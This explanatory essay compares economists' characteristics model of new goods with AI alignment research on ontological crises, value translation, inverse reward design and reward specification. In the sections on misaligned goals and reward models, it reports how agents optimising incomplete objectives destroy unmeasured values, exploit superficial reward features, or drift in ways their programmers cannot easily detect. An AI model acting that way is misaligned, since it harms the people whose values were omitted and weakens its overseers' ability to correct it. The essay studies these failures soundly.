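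Suppose a unit of appreciation is always worth £2 to an opera-goer. An hour of opera gives her five units in the first year, so she would pay £10 for it. After three years she understands opera better and gets 15 units, so she would pay £30. An economist who thought an hour still supplied five units would conclude that her taste weight had tripled to £6. Stigler and Becker would say that her taste had stayed the same and she had become better at listening. In Lancaster's terms, they place the change in the consumption technology instead of the utility function, so the technology differs between people and depends on each person's past experience.

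This theory is hard to test because it can explain almost any change in a person's choices. Somebody can always suggest that she has acquired a skill nobody has measured, just as an economist can make a characteristics model fit by adding unobserved characteristics. To test the theory, its defenders would have to predict which knowledge or skill will change, and by how much. A change in choices while knowledge, skill, income and prices all stay the same would be evidence against it.

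The anchoring experiments come closest to this. Participants had already heard the noise, and the digits of a social security number told them nothing about it. Anchors didn't affect how participants ranked the noise among other annoyances, so Stigler and Becker's defenders could argue that this suggests a stable dislike that people struggle to express in dollars. That defence doesn't cover the choice between noise and vinegar, which involved no money. But only 59 people took part, and the later evidence on random anchors is a good reason not to rely too heavily on one result.

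Even if people construct their preferences, a characteristics model may still have something to extend to a new good. In the experiments, participants consistently asked for more money to hear more noise, and nearly all the students preferred the keyboard to the trackball. Once people had made a first choice, their later ones were orderly, and a model fitted to those later choices could predict how they would value a similar good.

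The first valuation even carried over to sounds of a different kind. Ariely and colleagues played 44 students three unpleasant sounds, with anchors that rose from 10 to 90 cents for half and fell from 90 to 10 cents for the rest. The first anchor influenced the price of the third sound more than the most recent anchor did. An economist could have used the first two prices to forecast the third without knowing where those two prices came from.

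But such a forecast should be less reliable for the first product of its kind, because buyers have no earlier choices to be consistent with. In Hoeffler's experiments, people were also least sure how useful these products would be. Even the sign of a taste weight may be uncertain. In *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec question whether people always know if a familiar activity is pleasant or unpleasant.

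### Three reasons to order a hotter curry

Suppose a man who has always ordered mild curry at his local restaurant starts to order the hot one. An economist might conclude that his taste weight for chilli has increased. There are at least three possible explanations:

| What happened | What he orders elsewhere | What his old choices still reveal |
|---|---|---|
| He learned that this restaurant's hot curry contains less chilli than he had thought | Mild curry, as before | How much he likes chilli |
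| He had never eaten very hot food, tried some and found that he liked it | Hotter food | His guess about how much he would like it |
| He had eaten hot food for years and disliked it, but gradually came to enjoy it | Hotter food | What he used to like |

All three explanations produce the same sales at the local restaurant. His choices of other goods can separate the first from the other two, as with the cereal advertised for its fibre. To tell those two apart, the economist needs to know what he had eaten before. A free sample might have revealed his preference years earlier if he had never tried hot food, but if he had tried it many times and disliked it, a sample would only have confirmed his dislike at the time.

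Stigler and Becker would probably describe the gradual change as a growing skill in eating chilli, like the opera lover's skill in listening. Whether the change is in taste or skill matters less for forecasting than it seems to, because either way the diner's earlier orders underestimate how much he would enjoy a new chilli sauce, and the economist needs some way to predict the change.

The reason a shopper's taste weights appear to change matters more when an economist wants to know whether a new good makes the shopper better off. Suppose a hot sauce costs £3 a bottle, and the shopper's old choices imply that it is worth £1 to him, while his new ones imply £5. He gains nothing from its arrival if we use his old tastes, and £2 a bottle if we use his new ones. If he had never tried hot food, £5 is the better figure, because his earlier choices relied on a bad guess about whether he would like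 it. If he used to dislike chilli and now enjoys it, each valuation reflected his tastes at the time, and the economist can't tell from his purchases which one should count.

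## How does a change of ontology compare with the arrival of a new good?

The curry eater's tastes may have changed, but he always knew that he was choosing between curries. An agent whose model of the world changes can have stable values and still be unable to apply them, because the new model doesn't contain the things the agent valued. De Blanc proposed translating each state of the new model into states of the old one, and he worked out how an agent might find the translation by itself.

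### A corridor with an extra place

At each step in de Blanc's models, the agent acts, the world moves to a hidden state, and the agent receives a signal. For each action, a table T gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state. Another table, A, gives the probability of each signal in each state. The old and new models share actions and signals, but their states may differ.

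In his example, the agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so its utility function assigns 1 to that place and 0 to the others. The agent then learns that the corridor has five places, and its utility function assigns no values to those five.

The translation map φ (phi) gives the probability φᵢⱼ that new state j amounts to old state i. The new state's utility is the average of the old utilities, weighted by these probabilities:

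new utility of j = Σᵢ φᵢⱼ U(i)

To choose φ, de Blanc also uses a second map, ψ (psi), from the old states to the new ones. A good pair of maps lets either model stand in for the other. For example, the agent could predict the effect of a step to the right by translating its position into the four-place model, taking the step there and translating the result back. The answer should be close to what the five-place model predicts directly. With 0 for the old model and 1 for the new, the conditions for every action are

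ψT₀φ ≈ T₁ and φT₁ψ ≈ T₀

and the two models should also predict similar signals:

A₀φ ≈ A₁ and A₁ψ ≈ A₀

De Blanc adds up the mismatches, using a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, and looks for the pair of maps with the smallest total. The result doesn't depend on the names of the states. If the two models have the same structure, the maps should match each state with its counterpart.

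His program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. It sometimes got stuck on worse answers, but the best of ten runs gave this map:

| Place in the new corridor | What it amounts to in the old one | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | Place 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Place 2 | 0 |
| 3 | Place 2 or 3, with about equal probability | 0 |
| 4 | Place 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | Place 4 (right end) | 1 |

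The agent still heads for the right end of the corridor, as most people would expect. De Blanc remarks that translating a state into the other ontology and back nearly recovers the original. This is true of the two ends, but by his own figures the middle place comes back as itself only 28 per cent of the time, and otherwise as one of its neighbours, because the old corridor had no middle place to match it.

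He calls the method ad hoc. It works only on models with a finite number of states and is too slow for large ones. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and movements stay the same. He leaves continuous models for later work, so he does not apply the method to his example of an agent that switches from classical to quantum physics.

### The map as a consumption technology

Lancaster's matrix B has a column for each good and a row for each characteristic. De Blanc's φ has a column for each new state and a row for each old one, so the old states correspond to characteristics. An economist can fill in a cereal's column from the packet without asking what the buyer likes. Similarly, the agent can fill in a new state's column by comparing the two models' predictions without considering its goal.

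But each column of φ consists of probabilities that add up to 1, so De Blanc's map has to divide every new state among the old ones, however poorly they fit. It can't represent a new state that corresponds to nothing in the old model, whereas the matrix B can represent a good that supplies none of the listed characteristics.

For de Blanc's agent, a new state's utility is also an average of old utilities, so the agent can't value any new state more highly than the best old one. If its old model contained only sick and very sick patients, it would value a cured patient no more highly than a sick one. By contrast, cereal C, at a low enough price, could give a buyer more sweetness and more fibre than £12 had ever bought her.

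The map can also change an agent's behaviour when the new states are ordinary. Suppose the agent's goal had been to get as far right as possible, with utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 for the four places. For the five new places, the table compares the utilities φ gives with utilities that rise evenly from 0 to 3.

| Place in the new corridor | Utility under de Blanc's map | Utility that rises evenly |
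|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 |

Now suppose that the effort of each step lowers the agent's utility by 0.7. In the old corridor, an agent at the left end would have walked all the way to the right. Both columns of the table fit its old values, but they lead to different behavior in the new corridor. With the map's utilities, it would stop after one step, for a net gain of 0.3, because the whole walk would gain it only 0.2. With evenly rising utilities, it would again walk to the end.

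### New combinations, new distinctions and lost concepts

The comparison between new states and new goods works best when the new states are new combinations of things the agent already valued, as in some examples from physics. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) borrows from the philosophy of science the idea of a bridge law, which links a term in an old theory to terms in a newer one. In the best-known example, the temperature of a gas depends on the average kinetic energy of its molecules. An agent that knows this law can work out the temperature of any arrangement of molecules, including arrangements nobody has ever seen. It can therefore fill in every column of B and continue to keep a room at 20 degrees.

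Even a drastic change of ontology can therefore be harmless. With the bridge law, redescribing warm air as a collection of molecules is no harder to deal with than the launch of a breakfast cereal. Pärnpuu doubts that such a simple reduction would be enough for a move to quantum physics.

A new characteristic is harder to handle because it lets the agent tell apart states that used to look the same, and the agent's old values don't determine whether the difference matters. Suppose a hospital robot assigns a utility of 10 to any patient lying still. A better model then distinguishes patients who are asleep from those who are awake but paralysed. De Blanc's map translates both into "lying still", so both get 10.

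In effect, the map gives the new characteristic a taste weight of zero. An economist without data on DVD drives in 1995 would have known that a number was missing, but the robot has a complete utility function and no sign that anything is wrong.

A more careful robot could treat the old 10 as an average over patients of both kinds. If 95 per cent of motionless patients are asleep, then

0.95 × (utility of asleep) + 0.05 × (utility of paralysed) = 10

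The two utilities could both be 10, or they could be about 15.8 and −100. The economist had the same problem of one equation and two unknowns when the buyer bought only cereal A, but could learn more by waiting for prices to change and seeing what the buyer bought.

Redefined characteristics cause the most trouble. In the eighteenth century, many physicists believed that heat was a fluid, called caloric, that flowed from hot things to cold ones and that nobody could create or destroy. An agent from that time might have the goal of keeping as much caloric in a house as possible. Modern physics has no such fluid, so if the agent fills in B correctly, the row for caloric contains only zeros, and the agent no longer cares whether the house is warm or frozen.

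To keep its goal, the agent needs a different row, and there is more than one candidate. Caloric resembled thermal energy in some ways and entropy in others. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of a substance are consistent with its overall state. When a gas spreads into an empty chamber without exchanging heat with its surroundings, its thermal energy stays the same but its entropy rises. Whether the agent should open the valve therefore depends on whether it translates caloric as thermal energy or as entropy.

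De Blanc's method would do reasonably well with caloric in everyday cases. It matches states by how they behave, and in most respects a hot kettle behaves as a kettle full of caloric should. The method has much less basis for matching states where the old theory made wrong predictions, and those are the cases in which somebody has to choose between energy and entropy.

When the shopper learned that there were two kinds of fat, she could decide for herself whether to buy olive oil, and an economist could learn from her decision. Markets regularly produce such evidence. Nobody buys caloric or entropy, so the agent has no purchases to consult, and its designers may never have thought about the question.

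### Values without a fixed set of states

Perhaps utility should not be defined over complete states of the world. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, the AI researcher Abram Demski (2020) criticises a view he calls reductive utility, in which possible worlds are physical configurations of the universe and a utility function assigns each one a number. If the universe is made of quarks and the agent cares about beauty, the function has to calculate beauty from the arrangement of quarks. When the agent's theory of physics changes, the set of possible worlds changes too, and the function has to be redefined.

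Demski prefers a framework developed by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. In it, the agent assigns values directly to propositions, such as "the room is warm", and never has to describe a complete world. Tables and chairs have the same standing as quarks, since the agent infers all of them from experience. The values only have to be consistent with one another. If A and B can't both be true, then

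V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

where V is the value of a proposition and P its probability. The hospital robot's equation is an example of this rule, with "asleep" as A and "paralysed" as B. A robot built this way could go on valuing "lying still" at 10 while it worked out what to think of the two cases. This suggests that ontological crises come from tying utility to a fixed set of states, and that an agent which valued characteristics would avoid them.

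Vanessa Kosoy, another AI researcher, replied that the problem of ontology is real but that the framework offers only a hint of a solution. Somebody still has to specify the propositions' language and how the agent revises the propositions' values as it learns. In Lancaster's terms, a fixed list of characteristics has replaced a fixed list of states. The robot can't value "paralysed" until its language has a word for it, and even then the formula gives only an average.

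The problem is clearer with caloric. In Jeffrey's framework, a proposition's value is an average over the ways it could be true. Once the agent is certain that caloric doesn't exist, "this house is full of caloric" has no way to be true, so its value is undefined.

Kosoy also argues that solving the problem doesn't require giving up utility functions. She points to infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory she helped develop, which keeps them but restricts which preferences an agent can have.

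### Rescuing the utility function

If the list of characteristics has to change, the agent needs a rule for changing it. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests one in Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*. He imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is only the disordered movement of particles. They feel nothing when they picture particles moving, so they might conclude that real warmth doesn't exist and that nothing is worth caring about.

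Yudkowsky replies that physics explains what heat is made of but doesn't support this conclusion. The idea that heat is worthless unless it is a basic ingredient of the universe is a value judgement, which people are free to reject. His default rule is that if X turns out to consist of Y, we should value Y as we valued X. So someone who preferred warm summers to cold winters should still prefer them after learning what heat is made of.

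The rule is harder to apply to caloric, because caloric didn't turn out to consist of anything. Yudkowsky describes three options for someone who had decided that caloric was what made heat good. She could give up on heat altogether, look for whatever most resembles caloric, or go back to her liking for warmth from before she heard of caloric and apply it to heat as the new physics describes it. He calls the last option "rewind and rescue" and finds it the most appealing when a theory of value was built on a factual mistake.

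This only works if there is something to go back to that doesn't depend on the old theory. A person can go back to the feeling of warmth, which people had before they had any theory of heat. An AI programmed only to maximise caloric would have nothing to go back to unless its designer had also recorded why caloric mattered.

Yudkowsky's rule is part of extrapolated volition, a broader theory about what people would want if they knew all the facts. Arbital sums up that theory with a question: if someone asks for orange juice and you know the refrigerator contains none, should you bring her lemonade? Lancaster would have wanted to know what she liked about orange juice, which her request alone doesn't show. Lemonade may be a poor substitute if she wanted the vitamin C, but it will work well if she wanted something cold and sweet.

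Yudkowsky acknowledges that his rule leaves some questions undecided. Suppose people had always valued "heat" and had counted both fires and chilli peppers as hot. Once people learned from physics that the two were different, both would keep their value by default, but people might also decide that they had only ever cared about one. He also accepts that an agent that has erased its love of warmth is just as consistent as one that has attached it to moving particles. Consistency therefore can't decide between them, so he appeals instead to what seems sensible to somebody who is still confused.

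He is also unsure how far back to rewind. Christian theology, including the belief that God created all souls equal, helped inspire the movement against slavery. If we rejected every value with a mistaken belief in its history, we might lose some of the best ones, but keeping them all would preserve many cruel ones.

### Concepts that another model is sure to contain

*The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) considers an AI trying to serve a person whose model of the world differs from its own. Most of the things people value are latent variables, which a model infers rather than observes. For example, a woman may want people she will never meet to actually be happy, and she wouldn't be satisfied if the AI merely convinced her that they were.

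She may also want ghosts to be happy. The AI could use her model of the world, which contains ghosts, but its plans would then rest on false predictions. If it uses its own model, her values refer to something that model doesn't contain. Wentworth's problem is to find out which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables in a person's model.

The AI can learn little about this from her behaviour. Nothing she does affects the strangers, so her choices don't reveal how much she cares about them, just as purchases in 1995 didn't reveal the value of a DVD drive. The AI could describe its possible actions and ask her to rank them, but those actions may not fit her model either. Wentworth suggests that premodern people might not have been able to make sense of genetic engineering at all.

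The concept of a tree seems more likely to survive a change of ontology than the concept of a ghost. Even an alien with a very different model of the world would probably notice that it can learn about other trees by examining one, and so would form some concept of a tree. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, many different minds in the same world will tend to arrive at the same concepts. If that is right, a designer could write an AI's values in terms of those concepts and expect the values to last.

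Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when this is safe. Imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, such as two separate regions of a gas in a sealed container. Alice's concept is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once you know its value, neither region tells you anything more about the other.
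- Redundancy: you can work out its value from either region alone.

Temperature approximately meets both conditions. A thermometer in either region gives the same reading, and once you know that reading, you can learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one region from the exact positions of those in the other.

By the theorem, Alice's concept can then be calculated from any concept of Bob's that also satisfies mediation. Both regions reveal the temperature, so it is part of the information they share. Bob's concept has to account for all of that information, so it must contain the temperature.

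Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that no other kind of concept has this guarantee. Bob's concept might be a complete description of either region, so Alice's concept has to be recoverable from either description alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The result still holds when the conditions are only roughly true. In one example, Carol tosses a biased coin 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same again. The second batch almost always gives the same answer as the first, and leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about that first answer, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. By the theorem, anyone who knows the coin's bias has an uncertainty of at most about 0.12 bits about which side came up more often.

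This has an advantage over anything in the economics of new goods, because a designer can check the conditions before the ontology changes. If an eighteenth-century agent had valued temperature instead of caloric, its values would still have applied after physicists abandoned caloric theory, and its designer could have had some reason to expect that without knowing any modern physics.

The guarantee requires natural latents, which don't always exist, and the interesting ones are usually approximate. Alice and Bob must also make the same predictions about the two parts of the world, but people often adopt a new theory because the old one made a wrong prediction. Alice and Bob needn't agree about the rest of the world, so the theorem can still apply to whatever the old theory got right.

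The theorem also concerns only translation. It ensures that Alice can find her old concept inside Bob's, but Bob's may contain further detail, as the robot's new model of its patients did, and the theorem leaves open whether that detail should matter to her. And people can care about things that aren't natural latents, such as ghosts.

Wentworth and Lorell give some evidence that concepts tend to converge. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have most of the relevant concepts. Researchers have found recognisable human concepts inside neural networks, and different networks seem to represent things in similar ways. This is encouraging for concepts such as "tree" and "bicycle", but less so for "fairness" or "consent", about which people disagree even when they share the same model of the world.

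### Choosing the simplest extension

A designer could also give the agent a rule for choosing among the utility functions that fit its old values. The agent might choose the function that changes most smoothly between neighbouring states, the one with the shortest description, or the one that best respects the new model's symmetries (changes that leave the model's workings the same). In the five-place corridor, the smoothness rule would select the evenly rising utilities, and the agent would walk to the right end as before.

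Such rules can only break ties. If we swap left and right throughout the corridor, including in the agent's own movements and signals, the model works exactly as before. A utility function that fully respected this symmetry would assign both ends the same value, so the agent would lose its goal.

The rules can also conflict. For the tea drinker, simplicity favours √t + √b, which gives her no use for coffee. Symmetry between the three goods favours √t + √b + √c, which makes coffee a separate pleasure. Neither rule selects √(t + c) + √b, which most people would guess from knowing what the two drinks are like.

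### How people cope with new physics

The computer engineer Wei Dai imagines a robot that collects loose change around a house. Its goal refers to coins, furniture and people, and it works well until a prankster replaces its model of the world with particle physics. Its utility function then receives inputs it can't process, and the robot crashes.

A crash may be one of the safer outcomes. In a list of possible crises that Pärnpuu reports, the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong saw no danger in an AI that can no longer understand the world. He rated the danger highest when an AI's utility function still works but is very noisy, because its programmers would find the change hard to detect. Pärnpuu also describes Yudkowsky's suggestion that a diamond-making AI might reject the new physics, deciding that the world is still made of indivisible atoms and that its evidence for smaller particles is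 an illusion.

People have learned a lot of physics and can still act on their values. Wei Dai's explanation is that we never really change ontologies. We still think in terms of ourselves, other people and ordinary objects, and our values still refer to those. We use physics when we need to predict them better. A doctor may use biochemistry to predict whether a drug will relieve a patient's pain, but she doesn't have to decide which movements of particles count as pain.

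In Lancaster's terms, people keep the old rows of B and use new science to fill in the columns more accurately. This is the easiest kind of novelty to handle, so our success with it is weak evidence of how we would handle the other kinds.

Wei Dai doubts that losing faith in God, the usual human example of an ontological crisis, is a severe one. A world of people, objects and gods differs from a world of people and objects only in the number of gods, and the two are much closer to each other than either is to a world of particles. Losing faith can still be very painful, but most of what the believer cared about remains.

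He thinks the human method will stop working if technology changes the things our values refer to. Most people believe everyone should have an equal say, which is clear enough while each person has one mind and one body. If somebody could make a million working copies of her mind, or merge it with a friend's, we might be able to use physics to predict exactly what each copy would do, but we could not use it to decide how many votes they should have.

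## What happens when an AI system's goal is written as weighted characteristics?

Researchers have been writing artificial agents' goals as lists of weighted characteristics for more than twenty years, so there is some evidence about what such agents do when they encounter something new, although nobody has yet had to count the votes of a copied mind.

That evidence covers cases where the place or the task changes but the list of characteristics stays the same. None of the experiments below tests an agent under a change of ontology, in which the characteristics would stop making sense.

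### A reward in Lancaster's form

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Many researchers have written the reward for a state s as

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

where φ₁(s) is the amount of the first characteristic in that state and w₁ is its weight. The φ's for one state form a column of Lancaster's matrix B, and the w's are taste weights. A state the agent has never visited still gets a reward, as long as the agent can measure its characteristics.

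An agent passes through many states, so its choice is more like a week's shopping than a single box of cereal. It follows a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. If μ(π) lists how much of each characteristic the agent can expect to collect under policy π, with later amounts counting for less, then

value of π = w · μ(π)

where the dot means multiplying each total by its weight and adding the results. This is Lancaster's U(z) in its simplest form, in which each additional unit of a characteristic is worth as much as the last. That form did badly with vegetables, because it predicted that Wierenga's shoppers would buy only one kind all week. A designer can soften the assumption by choosing different characteristics, such as the square root of speed instead of speed.

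Taken far enough, this freedom allows the same two useless lists that an economist could write for the tea drinker. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a list with a separate characteristic for every state and action can express any reward. Like "coffee-ness", however, such a list gives no weight for a state nobody has tried. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, remark that the formula can express any reward because one of the characteristics could be the reward itself, which is the equivalent of listing "satisfaction" for the tea drinker.

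### Learning from two minutes of driving

Most drivers could not say how many metres of following distance they would give up to stay in the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng therefore wanted an agent to learn by watching someone drive. They assumed that the driver maximises a weighted sum of characteristics, and that the agent knows the characteristics but not their weights.

Their solution, called feature matching, doesn't require knowing the weights. If the agent finds a policy that collects almost the same total of every characteristic as the driver does, that policy must be worth almost as much to the driver, whatever the weights are. Similarly, someone shopping for the cereal buyer could bring home any basket with her usual amounts of sweetness and fibre.

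To find such a policy, the agent guesses weights under which the driver does better than every policy found so far. It then trains a new policy for those weights and repeats the process until no weights give the driver a clear advantage.

Abbeel and Ng tested this in a driving simulator with 15 characteristics, which recorded the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car. One of the two researchers demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. In the "nice" style, the driver avoided every collision, and the agent that copied it had almost none. In the "nasty" style, the driver tried to hit other cars and was in collision about 12 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for the agent that copied it.

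The agent's weights may differ from the driver's real ones, which matters if the options change. Suppose a shopper spends her £12 entirely on cereal A, which gives her 24 units of sweetness and 6 of fibre. A helper who matches those amounts serves her perfectly until cereal C appears at £2, a price at which her £12 would buy 18 units of each. Whether she would switch to C depends on her weights, which the helper never learned.

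The method also works to some extent with an incomplete list of characteristics. If the true reward includes something not on the list, the agent's shortfall is at most proportional to the largest resulting error in any state's reward, which is reassuring only if that error is small.

### New tastes, old surroundings

Barreto and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied agents that face one task after another in the same surroundings. They compared this to an animal that wants food when hungry and water when thirsty. The characteristics of food and water stay the same, but the weights change.

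For each policy it has learned, their agent stores the expected total of every characteristic. They call these totals successor features. Suppose one policy typically collects 5 units of food and 1 of water, and another collects 1 of food and 6 of water. With weights of 3 on food and 1 on water, the policies are worth 16 and 9. If the weights swap, they are worth 8 and 19. The agent can calculate the new values without further practice.

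The agent can also combine its policies by choosing, at each step, the action that scores highest under any of them with the new weights. Barreto and colleagues prove that, if the stored totals are accurate, the combined policy is at least as good as each of the old ones. They also prove a limit on how far it can fall short of the best possible policy, and this limit is tighter when the new weights are close to ones the agent has seen.

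In one test, an agent did 250 tasks in which it moved through four rooms, collected three kinds of object and headed for a goal. The value of each kind changed between tasks. The agent with successor features collected more than twice as much reward on average as one that reused old policies in a simpler way. In another test, a simulated arm trained on reaching 4 of 12 targets also improved at reaching the other 8. But its list of characteristics already included the distance to all 12, so the researchers had told it in advance what would matter in the tasks it hadn't practised.

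Lancaster kept the buyer's tastes fixed and added a good, whereas Barreto and colleagues kept the surroundings fixed and changed the tastes. According to *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), their method requires a set of features that can describe every task in the collection. *A New Representation of Successor Features for Transfer across Dissimilar Environments* (2021) relaxes a different requirement by letting the surroundings change too, and it treats the totals learned in the old surroundings as noisy measurements of the totals in the new ones.

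### Terrain that the designer never considered

A state can also contain something the designer never gave a meaningful weight. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues imagine an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. Her reward works well on the dirt and grass where she tests it, but the robot then encounters lava.

Alice's reward may include a weight for lava, but her tests contained no lava, so any other weight would have produced the same behaviour in those tests. The economist had the same difficulty with the DVD drive in 1995.

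Inverse reward design treats Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants. The robot assumes that she was likely to choose a reward that worked well, by her own standards, in the places she had in mind. It then infers which true rewards could have led her to write the one she did. Her choice is strong evidence about grass, because a wrong weight on grass would have produced bad routes in her tests. It provides no evidence about lava, so the robot remains as uncertain about lava as before.

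Uncertainty alone doesn't make the robot careful. Suppose each step lowers the reward by 1. A short route takes 6 steps and crosses one square of lava, and a long route takes 10 steps and avoids it. The robot thinks Alice's true weight on lava is equally likely to be 20, 0 or −20.

| True weight on lava | Value of the short route | Value of the long route |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | −10 |
| 0 | −6 | −10 |
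| −20 | −26 | −10 |
| Average | −6 | −10 |
| Worst case | −26 | −10 |

A robot that maximises the average takes the short route, just as it would if it believed the weight was zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst case, and it takes the long route.

The drawback is that the robot would also walk around a pot of gold, because the table would look the same if the unfamiliar square contained something Alice would have loved. Karni and Vierø's patient faced a similar choice when deciding how much to fear the unknown side effects of an untested drug. The researchers suggest that the robot should ask Alice, just as an economist would value hearing damage by asking people about it.

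The experiments used simulated maps with 5 per cent lava. In the easier versions, the robot had a lava detector that had never detected anything during Alice's tests. In the harder ones, it saw each square only as 50 numbers, and nobody had told it that lava existed. The cautious robot generally avoided lava in both cases, while one that took the reward literally often walked into it.

Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier had no label for lava, so it sometimes labelled lava as a target. This removed much of the information that made lava unusual before the robot began to reason about Alice's wishes. De Blanc's translation map has the same weakness, since it has to express every new state in terms of the old ones.

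In all these cases the situation was new, but the robot's sensors and list of possible characteristics stayed the same. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues briefly mention a case closer to a problem of ontology. If the robot saw terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of the three would express what Alice wants. The robot's uncertainty wouldn't help then, because the right reward wouldn't be among those it was considering. The later *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) also assumes that Alice's stated reward is a weighted sum of characteristics specified in advance.

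### When the goal leaves something out

The lava robot had reason to be unsure because it had met something new, but an agent that treats an incomplete list of characteristics as complete can do harm even when it meets nothing new. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a person who cares about several characteristics and gives an agent a goal that counts only some of them.

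Suppose the agent can divide 10 units of a resource between a and b. The true value is a × b, but the goal counts only a.

| a | b | What the goal counts | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

An agent that starts at (5, 5), which is worth 25, moves to (10, 0), which is worth nothing. If it starts at (2, 8), the true value rises at first, so its designers may think the goal is working.

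The paper's first theorem covers this example. If the agent always prefers more of the characteristics its goal includes, and can trade any characteristic for another, then every characteristic the goal omits will be at its lowest possible level wherever the agent settles. Otherwise the agent could still trade some of an omitted characteristic for more of an included one.

This need not be harmful. If the true value were a + b, then (10, 0) would be as good as (5, 5). The second theorem gives conditions under which the harm has no limit:

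- If the agent pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad. This tends to hold when each extra unit of a characteristic is worth less than the last, or costs more.
- At least one omitted characteristic can fall low enough.

Under these conditions, the agent will eventually push the true value below any level, whatever optimisation method it uses. In the a × b example, however, the loss stops at 25 because b can't fall below zero. The example also breaks the theorem's assumption that more of any characteristic is always better, since more a is worth nothing once b is gone.

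Leaving characteristics out of an AI system's goal can lower the true value even when that value is a simple sum, if each added unit of a characteristic uses up more of a shared limit than the last. In the paper's main example, a website's true value is the sum of its advertising revenue, the quality of its users' engagement, the diversity of its content and the well-being of its community. The squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. Suppose the site starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), for a total of 16, and its recommendation system counts only the first two. The total could rise as high as 20, with 5 of each. But if no amount can fall below zero, the system ends with about 7 of each characteristic it counts and none of the others, for a total of about 14, down from 16.

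An economist who leaves out a characteristic does less damage. Suppose her model of cereal demand ignores taste and predicts that a new bran cereal will sell well. Shoppers who try it and dislike it stop buying it, having lost little more than the price of a box. Taste still affects what they buy because they don't use her list to choose. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the agent acts on the list directly, and it can give up b without the agreement of anyone who cares about b.

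Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the person, somewhat like the shopper, see what has happened at regular intervals and either change the goal or switch the agent off. This isn't enough by itself. The agent might destroy a great deal of b for a tiny gain in a before she can react, so the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately.

She can do better if the agent never wastes resources. At each interval, she tells it to pursue whichever characteristic would currently benefit her most. At (2, 8), one more unit of a adds about 8 to the true value and one more unit of b adds about 2, so she chooses a. At (5, 5), the two gains are equal and she stops the agent. This requires her to notice what is happening to b, just as the shopper has to taste the cereal.

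Another remedy is to forbid the agent from changing anything its goal omits. If it starts at (4, 4) with 2 units to spare, it will then move to (6, 4), which raises the true value from 16 to 24. But someone must first tell the agent that b exists, and according to the paper, the set of things to protect is probably large and unknown.

Economists have studied a similar problem in contracts, where an employer can reward only what she can measure. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) notes that an AI system, like an employee, may improve the measure by sacrificing what the other party wanted.

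### Scoring answers against a checklist

Developers of language models have often used people's judgments rather than a written list of characteristics. They show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict the choice. The reward model then scores new answers while the language model is being trained. It can learn to reward superficial characteristics, including an answer's length and formatting.

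One alternative is to score several attributes separately. Nvidia's HelpSteer data, for example, contain ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A developer who multiplies each rating by a weight and adds the results is using Lancaster's formula, and can give verbosity a negative weight if answers become too long.

A newer method uses a rubric, which is a checklist of what a good answer should contain. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write one for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. Each rubric had between 7 and 20 criteria. A second model judged the answers, and one way to calculate the reward was

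reward = sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of all the weights

Essential criteria had a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and avoiding common mistakes 0.9. Suppose a rubric has two essential criteria, one important one and one mistake to avoid. An answer that misses one essential criterion and meets the rest scores 2.6/3.6, or 0.72.

The best version gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for one overall rating instead of using the formula. Compared with training in which the judge simply rated each answer from 1 to 10, it achieved relative gains of up to 31 per cent on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and up to 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weights easier to interpret but sometimes brittle.

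They also trained models on questions from HealthBench and tested them on 1,000 others:

| What the training used | Score, per cent |
|---|---|
| Expert answers to imitate | 20.4 |
| A rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9 |
| A rating from 1 to 10, with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8 |
| A rubric that a model wrote with a reference answer | 35.9 |

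Rubrics, which list what makes an answer good, added about 8 points to the plain rating. Reference answers, which are good answers to the same question, also added about 8, and the two together added 12.

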